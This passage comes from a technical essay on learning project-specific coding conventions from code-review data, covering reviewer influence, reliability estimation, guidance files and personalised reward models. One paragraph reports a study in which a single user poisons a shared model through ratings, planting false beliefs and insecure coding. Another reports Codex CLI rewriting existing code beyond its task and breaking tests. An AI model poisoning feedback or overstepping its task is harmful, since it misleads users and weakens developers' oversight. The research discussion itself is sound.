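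However, ownership is a rough measure of expertise. It rises with how much someone reviews, regardless of how well, and it depends on the size of the project. The only reviewer of a small library has an RSO of 1 and a weight of 7.4, while a leading reviewer who handles 5% of a very large project's pull requests has a weight of 2.9. Lin and colleagues cite a study of the OpenDev community, which found that a reviewer's coding experience had the largest effect on how useful their comments were, but that having previously written or reviewed the file made no significant difference.

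Reviewers also aren't experts on everything they comment on. Ana may be much better than Ben at spotting race conditions, where two parts of a program interfere with each other, and that is a reason to trust Ana's comments about them. But weighting each comment by its reviewer's expertise, whatever the topic, also gives Ana's opinions about helper functions more influence, without good reason. I think expert weight is defensible for comments that identify a fault someone can check, and hard to justify for comments about style, where P either has a rule or doesn't. A developer could sort comments by topic, as the researchers did by hand for their evaluation, and apply the weights only to comments about checkable faults.

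### Estimating reliability from agreement

A developer can try to estimate each reviewer's accuracy from the judgments themselves, rather than assume that senior reviewers are right more often. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979 for medical records, where several clinicians may assess the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their model assumes that every item has one true label and that each person makes errors at their own rates. The algorithm starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and measures how often each person departs from them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to people who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

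In a simplified version with two equally common answers, each reviewer $j$ has a single accuracy $a_j$, and their vote has the weight

$$\ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

A reviewer who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who guesses gets 0. This weighting works well for faults with a definite answer. A careful newcomer gains influence relative to a careless senior reviewer, regardless of how many comments either has written.

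It goes wrong when people disagree on principle. Suppose five of P's reviewers, including Ben, independently judge the same 100 pairs of patches. In 80 pairs, one patch has a fault and everyone picks the better patch 95% of the time. The other 20 differ only in whether the code uses a helper function. Four reviewers always choose the helper function, and Ben always chooses the code left in place. The algorithm takes the four reviewers' choice as the truth:

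| | Correct on faults | "Correct" on helper functions | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the other four | 76 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 96% | 3.18 |
| Ben | 76 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 76% | 1.15 |

Ben's vote now counts about a third as much as a colleague's. The reduction also applies to faults, where Ben is just as accurate as everyone else. A more detailed model could estimate accuracy separately for each topic, which would restore Ben's weight on faults. But it would still count Ben's view of helper functions as an error, because it can't represent a question with two acceptable answers.

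The developer can look for such cases by checking whether a reviewer's supposed errors follow a pattern. Ben's apparent errors on helper functions are all in the same direction, whereas carelessness should produce scattered errors.

Code review data also contain little of the overlap between reviewers that the method needs. In Qt Creator, 84% of patches had only one reviewer. When there is a second reviewer, it may often be the same prolific person. If all of P's other reviewers share changes only with Ana, the data show how often each of them agrees with Ana, but not who was right when they differed. An algorithm initialized to treat Ana as reliable will then measure how closely each reviewer agrees with Ana and report that as accuracy.

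### Models that learn their annotators

Language researchers noticed the influence of prolific contributors before developers trained models on code reviews at scale. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets of language-understanding questions written by crowd workers, a few of whom had written a large share. Models scored better when the input identified the writer, and they could often identify the most productive writers from the text alone. They also tended to do worse on questions by people who had written none of the training data. The paper recommended that different people write the training and test examples.

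Models in 2019 were much weaker than today's, so those effects may be a different size now, but the recommendation still applies to code review. If Ana wrote 60% of both the training and test comments, a model could score well by learning what she would say, and the score would not show how well it does with other reviewers.

Later work found that one person's habits can enter a dataset even when many people write it. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 language datasets. The sample questions often followed recognisable patterns, which crowd workers reproduced. An influence share calculated from the writers' names would look balanced for such a dataset. A senior reviewer who writes a project's review guide has the same sort of indirect influence, and so does a maintainer who alone writes the criteria for grading a model's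 patches.

### Reasons to misreport

So far, we have assumed that every reviewer gives an honest opinion. But Siththaranjan and colleagues note that pooling preferences into one reward implicitly uses the Borda count, which can give people a reason to misstate their preferences.

The earlier example with three versions of a fix shows how: A (exception), B (error value with a message) and C (error value without one). P's reviewers, 55% of the pool, honestly rank them A, B, C, and Q's rank them B, C, A, so B wins if everyone is honest. But P's reviewers can get the exception they want by pretending to think that an error message makes things worse:

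| Rankings that reviewers report | Borda count of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 55% | **72.5%** | 22.5% |
| P reports A, C, B | **55%** | 45% | 50% |
| P reports A, C, B and Q reports C, B, A | 55% | 22.5% | **72.5%** |

In the last row, Q's reviewers respond with a false ranking of their own to keep A from winning. C, the version with no message, wins instead, although every reviewer in both projects actually prefers B to C.

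A prolific reviewer could do this alone. P's side succeeds once slightly more than 35% of the pool reports the false preference for C over B, so one person in P with an influence share of 36% would be enough. Capping each reviewer's share well below that level would force such a person to recruit others.

Limits on influence give reviewers an incentive to use several accounts. If the reviewer with 600 comments spread them over 12 accounts with 50 each, that reviewer's share of influence would return to 60% under every rule in the earlier table, including equal weight for each account. A developer who relies on caps therefore has to know which accounts belong to the same person.

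Siththaranjan and colleagues make a theoretical argument and present no evidence that code reviewers behave this way. Most reviewers comment to improve the change in front of them and may not know that anyone will train a model on their comments. The incentive is more realistic when a company tells its engineers that their reviews will shape its coding assistant.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user with no special access could deliberately cause lasting changes in a shared model just by talking to it and rating its answers. The changes included false factual beliefs and a tendency to write insecure code. A few hundred interactions were enough, and performance on a general test barely changed, so a developer who looked only at such tests would probably not notice.

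Their tests used models with 7 billion parameters and small training sets. The hostile feedback made up a much larger fraction of those sets than one person's ratings would at a big company. But Hillel and colleagues cite other work which found that the number of malicious examples matters more than their proportion. If that also holds for feedback, a low influence share is weaker protection than it seems, and a developer should also limit the number of examples from one person. An honest reviewer with strong tastes is a different case, because ordinary review comments aren't designed to change a model.

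### Auditing one reviewer's influence

An influence share measures a reviewer's part in what goes into training. To measure that reviewer's effect on the trained model, a developer can retrain it without the reviewer's judgments and compare the two versions on questions where reviewers are known to disagree.

The comparison needs a control, because removing 600 of 1,000 comments would alter any model. The developer should therefore also train a version without 600 comments chosen at random, and repeat each run with different random seeds to see how much the results vary anyway. Take the case where Ana likes helper functions and the other eight reviewers are split evenly:

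| Training data | Weighted support for helper functions | Model's use of them at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 comments | 80% | 99.9999% |
| 600 random comments removed | About 80% | Almost 100% |
| Ana's 600 comments removed | 50% | 50% |

The model's behaviour changes only when the developer removes Ana's comments, so the habit came from those comments and not from the amount of data. That doesn't prove Ana's influence was harmful, though. If the model also stops flagging race conditions, the developer has a reason to keep Ana's comments on that subject.

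Removing a reviewer's comments can also understate that person's influence. If two prolific reviewers share a preference, removing either one's comments may change little, so the developer should also remove both sets together. Reviewers who work with Ana may also have adopted Ana's habits or stopped arguing about them. Their comments then reflect Ana's preferences too, and removing comments according to who wrote them won't reveal that influence.

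Retraining is affordable for a small reward model, but expensive for a large coding model and a long list of reviewers. Influence functions offer a cheaper estimate. They approximate how the model's errors on a chosen set of validation examples would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models, using this formula for a training example $d_i$:

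$$I(d_i) = -\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(d_i)$ is the direction that increases the loss on the example. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, so the formula has a minus sign. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the direction that increases the validation loss. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and adjusts for how easily the parameters move in each direction. A positive result means the example makes the model worse on the validation set. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impossible for a large model, so the researchers approximated it and compressed each example's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

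To test the method, they altered 4–7% of the labels in a chatbot dataset to favour long or flattering answers. Influence estimates identified the altered labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection did. In the original data, human annotators agreed that 47 of 100 flagged examples were mislabelled.

Adding up the influence estimates for all of Ana's comments gives a rough measure of Ana's effect. This measure is least reliable for the most prolific reviewers, because the formula describes a tiny change in weight, and removing 60% of the data is a very large change. It is therefore sensible to use influence estimates to screen many reviewers, then retrain without the few who stand out.

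The validation set determines what counts as harm. In another of Min and colleagues' experiments, a simulated expert called Alice labelled the validation examples, and the estimates helped a less skilled labeller called Bob to judge more like Alice. That is useful if Alice is right. But if Ana's judgments formed the validation set for P, the method would flag Ben's comments about helper functions as damaging, and the reverse would happen if Ben's judgments were used. A developer can run the estimate once with each reviewer's judgments as the validation set, which takes little computation once the gradients are stored. A comment that is harmful by every reviewer's judgments is probably a mistake, while one that is helpful by some and harmful by others suggests a difference in taste or convention.

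## Giving the model each project's conventions as written guidance

Capping Ana's influence makes a pooled reward fairer, but the reward still doesn't distinguish P from Q. One solution is to keep a single shared model and include each project's conventions as text in the model's input. When a record is missing, the guidance for P is to raise an exception and the guidance for Q is to return an error value. The weights are the same in both projects, whereas other methods adapt the weights or the reward.

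The text usually comes from a guidance file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which sits in the repository and tells coding agents how to work there. The software that runs the agent automatically adds this file to the model's input, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Much?*. In February 2026, they found files associated with coding agents, including guidance files, in 12% of 128,018 GitHub projects.

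A maintainer can change a written rule in a pull request, and the agent will get the new version on its next task. One person may still write all the rules, but colleagues can read them and object, which they can't easily do with a preference stored in a model's weights.

Projects already use guidance files to give opposite instructions about style. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found that their rules most often concern code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow. Among files with rules about code review, 7.0% have a rule that reviewers should check style, and 7.7% have a rule that they shouldn't nitpick it. One model can serve both groups by following each project's instructions, even though no single reward would satisfy both.

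The harder part is finding out what to write, because many conventions are unwritten or scattered across a repository.

### RepoNorm: finding rules in documents and code

RepoNorm, released in October 2026, writes guidance for a project before anyone gives an agent a task there. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, represent each rule, or norm, by four parts:

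$$n = (r, s, c, e)$$

Here $r$ is the required behaviour, $s$ the files it covers, $c$ the condition under which it applies and $e$ any exception.

Some norms are written down. A program scans contributor guides, documentation and configuration files, and a language model extracts candidate rules from them. From the sentence "For new tests, use pytest" (pytest is a Python testing tool), the model would record the rule, the tests folder as its scope, and "when adding new tests" as its condition. The program checks that the quoted sentence appears in the source, and a separate model call checks that the rule is no broader than the sentence. A candidate that required pytest for all existing tests would fail the second check.

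RepoNorm infers other norms from the code. He and colleagues illustrate this with Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text. Jinja has functions called filters, which transform values in a template. The inference goes as follows:

1. The model notices that the filters `first` and `random` both return Jinja's "undefined" value, which stands for a missing result, when their input is empty.
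2. It proposes that every filter that turns a sequence into a single value should do this.
3. The program lists all the functions in the filters file, and the model checks which ones the rule covers and whether they follow it. `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` do. But `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string.
4. These counterexamples show that the rule is too broad. RepoNorm narrows it to filters that select one element from their input, then checks again. All five remaining filters comply.

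`min` and `max` share a helper function, so RepoNorm doesn't count them as independent evidence.

Narrowing a rule until its counterexamples disappear is risky because it can make almost any pattern look consistent. The narrower rule makes sense here because an empty list has no element to select, while its sum is zero. RepoNorm allows only one such revision at this stage and one more during final verification.

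In final verification, the system accepts each candidate, rejects it or sets it aside for review. It can consult the project's Git history to settle a specific question, but it can't accept or reject a candidate on that history alone. For example, when Jinja's developers moved the asynchronous version of `first` into the same file as the ordinary one, they still had it return an undefined value for empty input, which supports the rule.

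RepoNorm then delivers the accepted norms as a folder of text files, organized by the parts of the code they apply to. Each norm comes with its evidence and a label marking it as a requirement, a recommendation or an observed habit. An agent editing Jinja's filters file can open the norms for that file. The same arrangement would let the Linux kernel's networking and IIO subsystems have different rules in one repository.

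In P, this method should find the convention about exceptions if the existing code follows it. It should find no rule about helper functions if some null checks use them and others don't, which is the right result for a matter of taste. But it examines only the code, not who wanted it written that way, so if Ana has had her way for years, her preference will look like a convention.

**Effects on agents.** He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six Python repositories. Three models attempted each task without extra guidance and again with RepoNorm's norms. They measured the share of applicable norms that each solution followed, averaged over tasks, using 160 reference norms they had compiled without looking at RepoNorm's output.

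| Model | All norms, without → with RepoNorm | Contribution norms | Behavioural norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% → 72.6% | 33.8% → 49.2% | 96.5% → 96.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9% → 68.7% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% → 63.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% | 87.6% → 90.3% |

The relative gains in compliance were 7.42–10.77% for all norms and 31.64–45.44% for contribution norms, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, notes on changes, style and type annotations. Compliance with contribution norms rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but even the best model broke half of them.

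A task from Jinja shows why agents miss these norms. The project's guide requires a changelog entry for every code change. Without RepoNorm, Qwen extended a filter, added tests, updated the documentation in the code and passed all 171 functional checks, but didn't add a changelog entry. The task description didn't mention the changelog, and the tests didn't check it.

The three models also tried the tasks with general documentation from a tool called CodeWiki. This barely changed compliance, so the gain from RepoNorm probably came from stating obligations and not just from adding text.

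RepoNorm's effect on whether the code works is less certain. The share of tasks where the code passed all functional tests rose by 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points, but the increase wasn't statistically significant for any model. Solutions that passed every test and followed every norm remained rare. Of the 121 tasks, DeepSeek produced such a solution for 10, Qwen for 6 and Gemini for 2.

**Accuracy and coverage.** In a sample of 300 accepted norms, 86% were correct in every detail. The average package contained about 142 norms, so about 20 would have had an error. The packages fully covered 22% of the reference norms. When an automated reviewer also admitted candidates that RepoNorm had set aside, full coverage rose to 52.5%, but precision fell to 75%. The average package grew to about 448 norms, of which more than 100 would have had an error.

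I think the cautious default is better for conventions. If a rule is missing, the agent can still look at the surrounding code, but a false rule may lead it to ignore that code. The results also come from small repositories with one run per task, and He and colleagues didn't test which steps produced the gains.

### Learning to Commit: comparing attempts with merged changes

An agent can also write its own guidance by practising on a project's past changes. In *Learning to Commit* (March 2026), Li, Xu and colleagues gave an agent an old version of a repository and a description of a change that the developers later made. The agent wrote its own version without seeing theirs, then compared the two and revised a "skill document", adding, correcting or removing entries about how the project does things. After several rounds, it used the document on new tasks.

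The researchers tested this on one internal repository, which contains software for reinforcement learning. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, learned from 24 past commits and then attempted seven later tasks. The agent built the document in four ways. It worked through the commits in sequence or in parallel, and used either all of them or only those in the same category as the test task. One measure was file overlap, the number of files that both the agent and the developers changed, divided by the number that either changed:

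| How the agent built the document | Overlap with the document | Overlap without it |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, all commits | 80% | 61% |
| In parallel, same category | 80% | 68% |
| In parallel, all commits | 81% | 72% |
| In sequence, same category | 71% | 71% |

The best setting shows a gain of 19 points and another shows none. The scores in the last column should be about equal, since the agent there had no document, but they range from 61% to 72%. Much of the largest gain could therefore be chance. With only seven tasks, a single result also has a large effect. On one task, the agent with the document changed exactly the right file and the agent without it changed the wrong one, which alone makes a 14-point difference in the average.

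The document didn't improve code style. In the setting that Li and colleagues describe in detail, two AI judges preferred the agent's style without the document in 38% of comparisons and with it in 27%. The document seemed more useful for avoiding redundant code and matching the developers' logic, which maintainers also care about but which are different from following conventions.

This method also treats the merged change as the correct answer, although it is just one of the acceptable versions. If Ana wrote it, the agent may record her helper function as a project pattern. Comparing changes by several authors before adding an entry would reduce this risk.

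### Turning review comments into rules

RepoNorm and Learning to Commit learn mainly from code and its history. Review comments can add reviewers' objections to code that the author removed before the merge, and sometimes their reasons for objecting.

Qodo, a company that sells code review tools, has a feature called Rule Miner that turns review comments into rules. According to Qodo's *Codify What Your Best Reviewers Already Know with Rule Miner*, the tool searches merged pull requests for specific comments that led the author to make the suggested fix. When the same kind of fix recurs, it becomes a rule that Qodo's AI reviewer enforces on later changes. In the company's example, about 200 pull requests produced roughly 97 suggestions. Authors accepted 11, which became five rules. This is the vendor's own description, and it doesn't report how many of the rules were right.

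Qodo treats acceptance as confirmation that a comment reflects a team standard and not one person's preference. But an author may accept a suggestion because that is quicker than arguing with a reviewer who can hold up the merge. The example also has few accepted fixes per rule. If each rule needed at least two, four of the five rules had exactly two, and the same reviewer could have suggested both.

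Suppose P's reviewers have looked at 41 changes that contained no helper function:

| Reviewer | Changes without a helper function | Requests to add one |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 10 |
| Ben | 9 | 0 |
| The other seven | 20 | 1 |

If the code authors complied each time, the record contains 11 specific, accepted and repeated requests. These look like a consensus even though reviewers other than Ana asked for a helper function only once in 29 opportunities. An AI reviewer that enforced the rule would require helper functions from Ben as well. After a year or two, most of P's code would contain them, and a tool that infers conventions from code might independently find the same rule.

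A developer can guard against this by requiring that a proposed rule have support from several reviewers, and by counting how often other reviewers approved code that broke it without objecting. Comments that ask for the opposite are stronger evidence against the rule than these approvals. Finally, the developer should open a pull request that adds the rule to the guidance file and links to the original comments, so that a maintainer can accept or refuse it openly.

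These checks work better for conventions than for faults. A security specialist may be the only reviewer who notices a certain vulnerability, and a rule about it shouldn't need a second reviewer's support if a test can confirm the problem. A project with one reviewer has no consensus to measure, so the developer has to ask that reviewer which comments are meant as rules.

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened to rules mined from code review comments at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. Developers there can run a system called Kleene on their code before they open a pull request. To choose which comments to turn into rules, Kleene has a model review the original change without seeing the human comment. If the model makes the same point in any of up to three attempts, Kleene discards the comment,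 because a rule would add little.

This filter is a clever way to select knowledge that the model lacks. In the earlier formula, it removes much of general quality and leaves more convention, but it also leaves taste. A model is unlikely to guess Ana's personal preferences, so her comments about helper functions could easily pass the filter. Asada and colleagues also list the signals that similar tools use to decide which rules to keep, such as recurrence, acceptance and judgments of value, but the list doesn't include the number of different reviewers who made the point.

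Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one opportunity to apply. Kleene's reviewing model cited 259 of them in draft comments, and 94 of the 464 (20.3%) led to a recorded code change. The other rules may still be useful, since the situations they describe may not have come up or the model may have failed to look up the rules. The records don't show which.

The wording of the rules is a bigger concern. The researchers examined 12 rules. Later comments had cited 56 clauses from these rules as reasons. Only two were explicit in the original review threads. Another 38 added something to what a reviewer had written, and the researchers could find no source for the remaining 16.

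In one case, a reviewer suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of items in a list. The model that turned this suggestion into a rule added a warning about operations that do more work with each item. A later comment cited the warning to object to a notification inside a loop. The objection may have been sensible, but no reviewer had made it. A link from a rule to a real comment therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer would agree with the whole rule.

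Asada and colleagues also compared the rules with the unedited comments on 20 constructed code changes. Ten contained a problem that the model should have reported. It caught three without guidance, eight with the original review thread and all ten with the rule. On five changes where an exception to the rule applied, the model still requested a forbidden change four times with the thread and twice with the rule. These numbers are too small to establish a difference between the thread and the rule, and the researchers could see the rules when they built the test. Still, reviewers rarely mention exceptions in their comments, so writing them into a rule could plausibly help.

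### AutoCommenter: settling the rule before training

Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, trained Google's AutoCommenter only on human review comments that linked to a best-practices document. This restriction left about 800,000 examples and avoids much of the problem of reviewers' differing tastes. The model reads a source file and predicts where it breaks a documented practice, along with a link to the relevant document. For example, it can flag a Go function whose descriptive comment doesn't begin with the function's name.

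AutoCommenter doesn't read the documents while it reviews. It learned from past comments when each document applies. But requiring those comments to link to a document limits how much one reviewer can influence the model. If P trained a model this way, Ana could write hundreds of comments about helper functions without affecting it unless she persuaded her colleagues to document the practice. Ben could argue against documenting it before the model was trained.

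Documentation didn't end disagreement at Google, though. One guideline discourages command-line flags (settings that users choose when they start a program) in library code. But some libraries exist to offer many such settings, and reviewers don't enforce the guideline in older code. AutoCommenter hadn't learned these exceptions. It also flagged missing full stops in code comments, which human reviewers often let pass.

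Among early users, about 54% of the comments that received feedback got a positive response. Vijayvergiya and colleagues then asked 15 developers to rate about 370 comments and identified 17 links that led to comments people couldn't usefully act on. Suppressing those links would have raised the positive share to 66%. After suppressing five more and rewriting the summaries of frequently cited practices, the team reached its target of 80%. Reviewers may not want a tool to enforce every documented rule, so their reactions are a useful second check.

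Rules also changed after reviewers had cited them. Google revised its guidance on Python imports in early 2022, but the training data included comments from before the change. Within days of the first release, users reported many comments based on the old rule. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team added a filter to block those comments. When rules are in written guidance rather than a model's weights, a maintainer can correct the file instead.

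AutoCommenter depends on Google having extensive style guides and reviewers who cite them, and few small projects have either. The approach also excludes good conventions that nobody has documented, so it would work best with a method that proposes new rules, such as RepoNorm or comment mining.

### Whether guidance files help

Most tests of guidance files have measured whether agents solve more tasks, and have found little benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while files written by language models lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. Including a file usually increased costs, by more than 20% on average.

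*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness from context files in three Python repositories, but it could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The files sometimes changed how agents worked, for example by reducing unnecessary runs of the full test suite. Evidence on efficiency is also mixed, since *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced.

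Guidance may still help with conventions even if it doesn't improve functional test results, since a functional test usually passes whether or not a change has a changelog entry or uses the project's preferred names. He and colleagues measured compliance separately and found clear gains. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents generally followed the instructions in the files, but that repository overviews didn't help. They recommend using the files for things an agent couldn't learn from the project's README, such as unusual conventions. P's file should therefore mention exceptions before it describes the folder structure.

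### When rules and existing code disagree

Agents also pick up conventions from the code around their change. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 5,625 trials with four agents and six pairs of equally functional choices. In one pair, which resembles the difference between P and Q, a web application that can't find a record can either return an error response directly or raise an exception for central code to handle.

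When the repository had no relevant examples, all four agents preferred the same option in each pair. But when all the existing code used the other option, they switched to it in 359 of 360 trials. The task description told them to follow existing conventions without saying what those were. In four open-source repositories, the agents matched the nearby code's error handling in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify.

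P and Q may therefore not need a written rule about errors if their code is consistent. But agents are much more likely to follow examples close to the code they are writing. They adopted a style in 96% of trials when three examples of it were in files for the same type of data, but in only 4% when the three examples were in files for a related type. Agents can therefore easily miss a project-wide convention if the nearest code is an exception to it.

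A written rule is most useful when a project wants to depart from its old code. Zhu and colleagues set all the existing code against a new target and varied the guidance:

| Guidance | Working solutions that met the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule with priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

In the four open-source repositories, putting such a rule in the guidance file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 of 120. Two of the 120 runs ignored the requested style. If agents followed P's and Q's rules equally well, they would use the wrong style about 2% of the time in each project. In the earlier example, no method that ignored the project could get that rate below 20% overall.

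**Outdated rules.** Because agents tend to follow written rules, an outdated rule causes trouble. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the guidance file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction but seeing the code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent.

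Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

This works if the file is old and the code is current, which was true of every project in the experiment. Suppose, however, that P decides today to switch from exceptions to error values. All its existing code contradicts the new rule, and the same sentence would tell an agent to ignore the decision. The agent can't tell from the disagreement alone which source is newer. A dated rule would give it more to go on:

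```text
Since October 2026, new code returns errors as values.
Older code still raises exceptions. Do not convert it in unrelated changes.
```

The first line resembles the priority rules that worked for Zhu and colleagues. The second should discourage the kind of rewriting Codex CLI did, though neither experiment tested this format.

Many files don't get this kind of care. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. Research cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* found that elsewhere four in five sets of instructions had been edited, but 74% of the directives gave no reason. A rule with no stated reason is harder to remove because maintainers can't easily tell when it has stopped being useful.

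Two written rules can also contradict each other. A fixed order of priority at least makes the choice between them predictable. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a review system that ranks a project's rules first, a user's personal rules second, and the built-in defaults last. Each file gets the most specific rule that applies to it.

Coding agents differ in which files they load. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of 11 agents, Mistral Vibe loads a folder's AGENTS.md when it reads a file in that folder. Hermes looks for several file names in a set order and uses the first one it finds. If a project updates its AGENTS.md but forgets its CLAUDE.md, two agents may follow different conventions on the same task. A project can avoid this by keeping its rules in one file and having the others refer to it.

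Even a clear order of priority can't settle every case. Gleixner's clock code belonged to both networking and timekeeping, and neither subsystem's rules were more specific than the other's. The maintainers of such shared files have to agree on a rule and write it down, or an agent will follow whichever guidance it happens to load.

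## Adapting reward models to projects and reviewers

A guidance file covers only the conventions that someone has written down. A reward model can also learn unwritten ones from reviewers' judgments, if it takes the project or the reviewer as an input. This is difficult for projects with few judgments. Project P may have thousands and project Q a few dozen, and most of Q's will be about faults that reviewers on any project would object to, so they will reveal little about Q's own conventions.

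### Five ways to condition a reward

The simplest option is to add a label, such as the project's name, to the reward model's input. This requires no separate fitting for each project, but the name must appear often enough in the training data for the model to associate it with the project's conventions. The name of a project added after training gives the model no information about that project's conventions.

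A reward model can use a learned vector to adapt to people who were not in its training data. In variational preference learning (VPL), a 2024 method developed for chatbots, an encoder network converts some of a person's past comparisons into a vector, or list of numbers, and the reward model receives the vector along with the text to score. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) explain in *LoRe* that noise in the vector during training pushes the reward model to give meaningful scores across the whole range of possible vectors, including those of new people.

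LoRe uses a low-rank reward. The model scores every output on a small set of shared features, and each person or project has its own weight for each feature. With eight features, adapting to a new project means estimating eight weights.

An adapter has far more parameters to train. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights, trains two small matrices and adds their product to the frozen weights. For Code Llama, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, that still leaves about 40 million to train, according to *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025). *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) reduces the number of parameters for each user by sharing one matrix, $B$, among all users. Each user $i$ has a separate second matrix, $W_i$, and the change to the weights is $BW_i$.

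The last option is a separate model for each project or person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that separate reward models needed about 25 times as many answers from each user to perform as well as PReF, the paper's own low-rank method.

| Option | What the developer fits for each project or person | Tested on code? |
|---|---|---|
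| Label | Nothing separate | With quality criteria as labels, not projects |
| Learned vector | A vector | Yes, for generating code |
| Low-rank reward | A few weights | No, only on chat and summaries |
| Adapter | Millions of parameters | Yes, for code completion |
| Separate model | All parameters | Yes, for code completion |

There seems to be no published test of a reward model conditioned on a project or a reviewer. The reward model in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), which distinguishes good code reviews from bad ones with 75% accuracy, takes a query and a patch as input. The case for conditioned rewards in code review therefore rests on chatbot research, related coding tasks and arithmetic.

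### Fitting a new project's weights

In a low-rank reward, the score that project $j$ gives to code $y$ for task $x$ is

$$r_j(x,y) = w_j^{\top}\phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{jk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are the shared features and $w_{jk}$ is the weight that project $j$ puts on feature $k$. The developer first learns the features and the weights together, from projects with plenty of data. When a new project arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only its weights, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty:

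$$-\sum \log\sigma\!\left(w^{\top}\left[\phi(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-\phi(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\right]\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-\bar{w}\rVert^2$$

The penalty keeps the weights close to the average project's, $\bar{w}$, unless the data support different values. (PReF's penalty pulls them towards zero instead.) With the features fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression and has a single best solution. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found that methods that fit a new user's weights by optimisation took about a tenth of a second per user (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*).

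Suppose one feature is +1 for code that raises an exception and −1 for code that returns an error value. In the earlier pool, where reviewers chose exceptions 80% of the time, the average weight on this feature is 0.69. Now Q joins, and all its comparisons favour error values. With $\lambda = 1$, the model's prediction changes quickly:

| Comparisons from Q | Predicted chance that Q prefers an error value |
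|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 20 | 95% |

A comparison changes the weight only if its two versions report errors differently. Q could supply a hundred comparisons without correcting the model if none of them met this condition. PReF therefore asks the user about the pair of answers whose predicted preference is most uncertain. With this method, 15 comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A developer could do the same when a project installs a coding agent, by showing a maintainer two versions of a fix that report errors differently and asking which one belongs in the project.

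The weights also need to allow opposite signs. LoRe requires them to be positive and add up to 1, so P and Q can't weight a single feature in opposite directions. They would need one feature for liking exceptions and another for liking error values. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on simulated users with conflicting preferences. With one feature, LoRe predicted the users' choices 51% of the time, while a version with signed weights predicted them 89% of the time. With two features, LoRe matched the signed version.

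A harder limit is that no set of weights can express a convention that is missing from the features. If no training project sorts its variable declarations by length, the developer can't fit the Linux networking subsystem's preference for that layout, however many comparisons the maintainers supply. Low-rank rewards therefore suit projects that combine familiar preferences in a new way, but an unusual rule still needs written guidance or an adapter.

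### Results with real people

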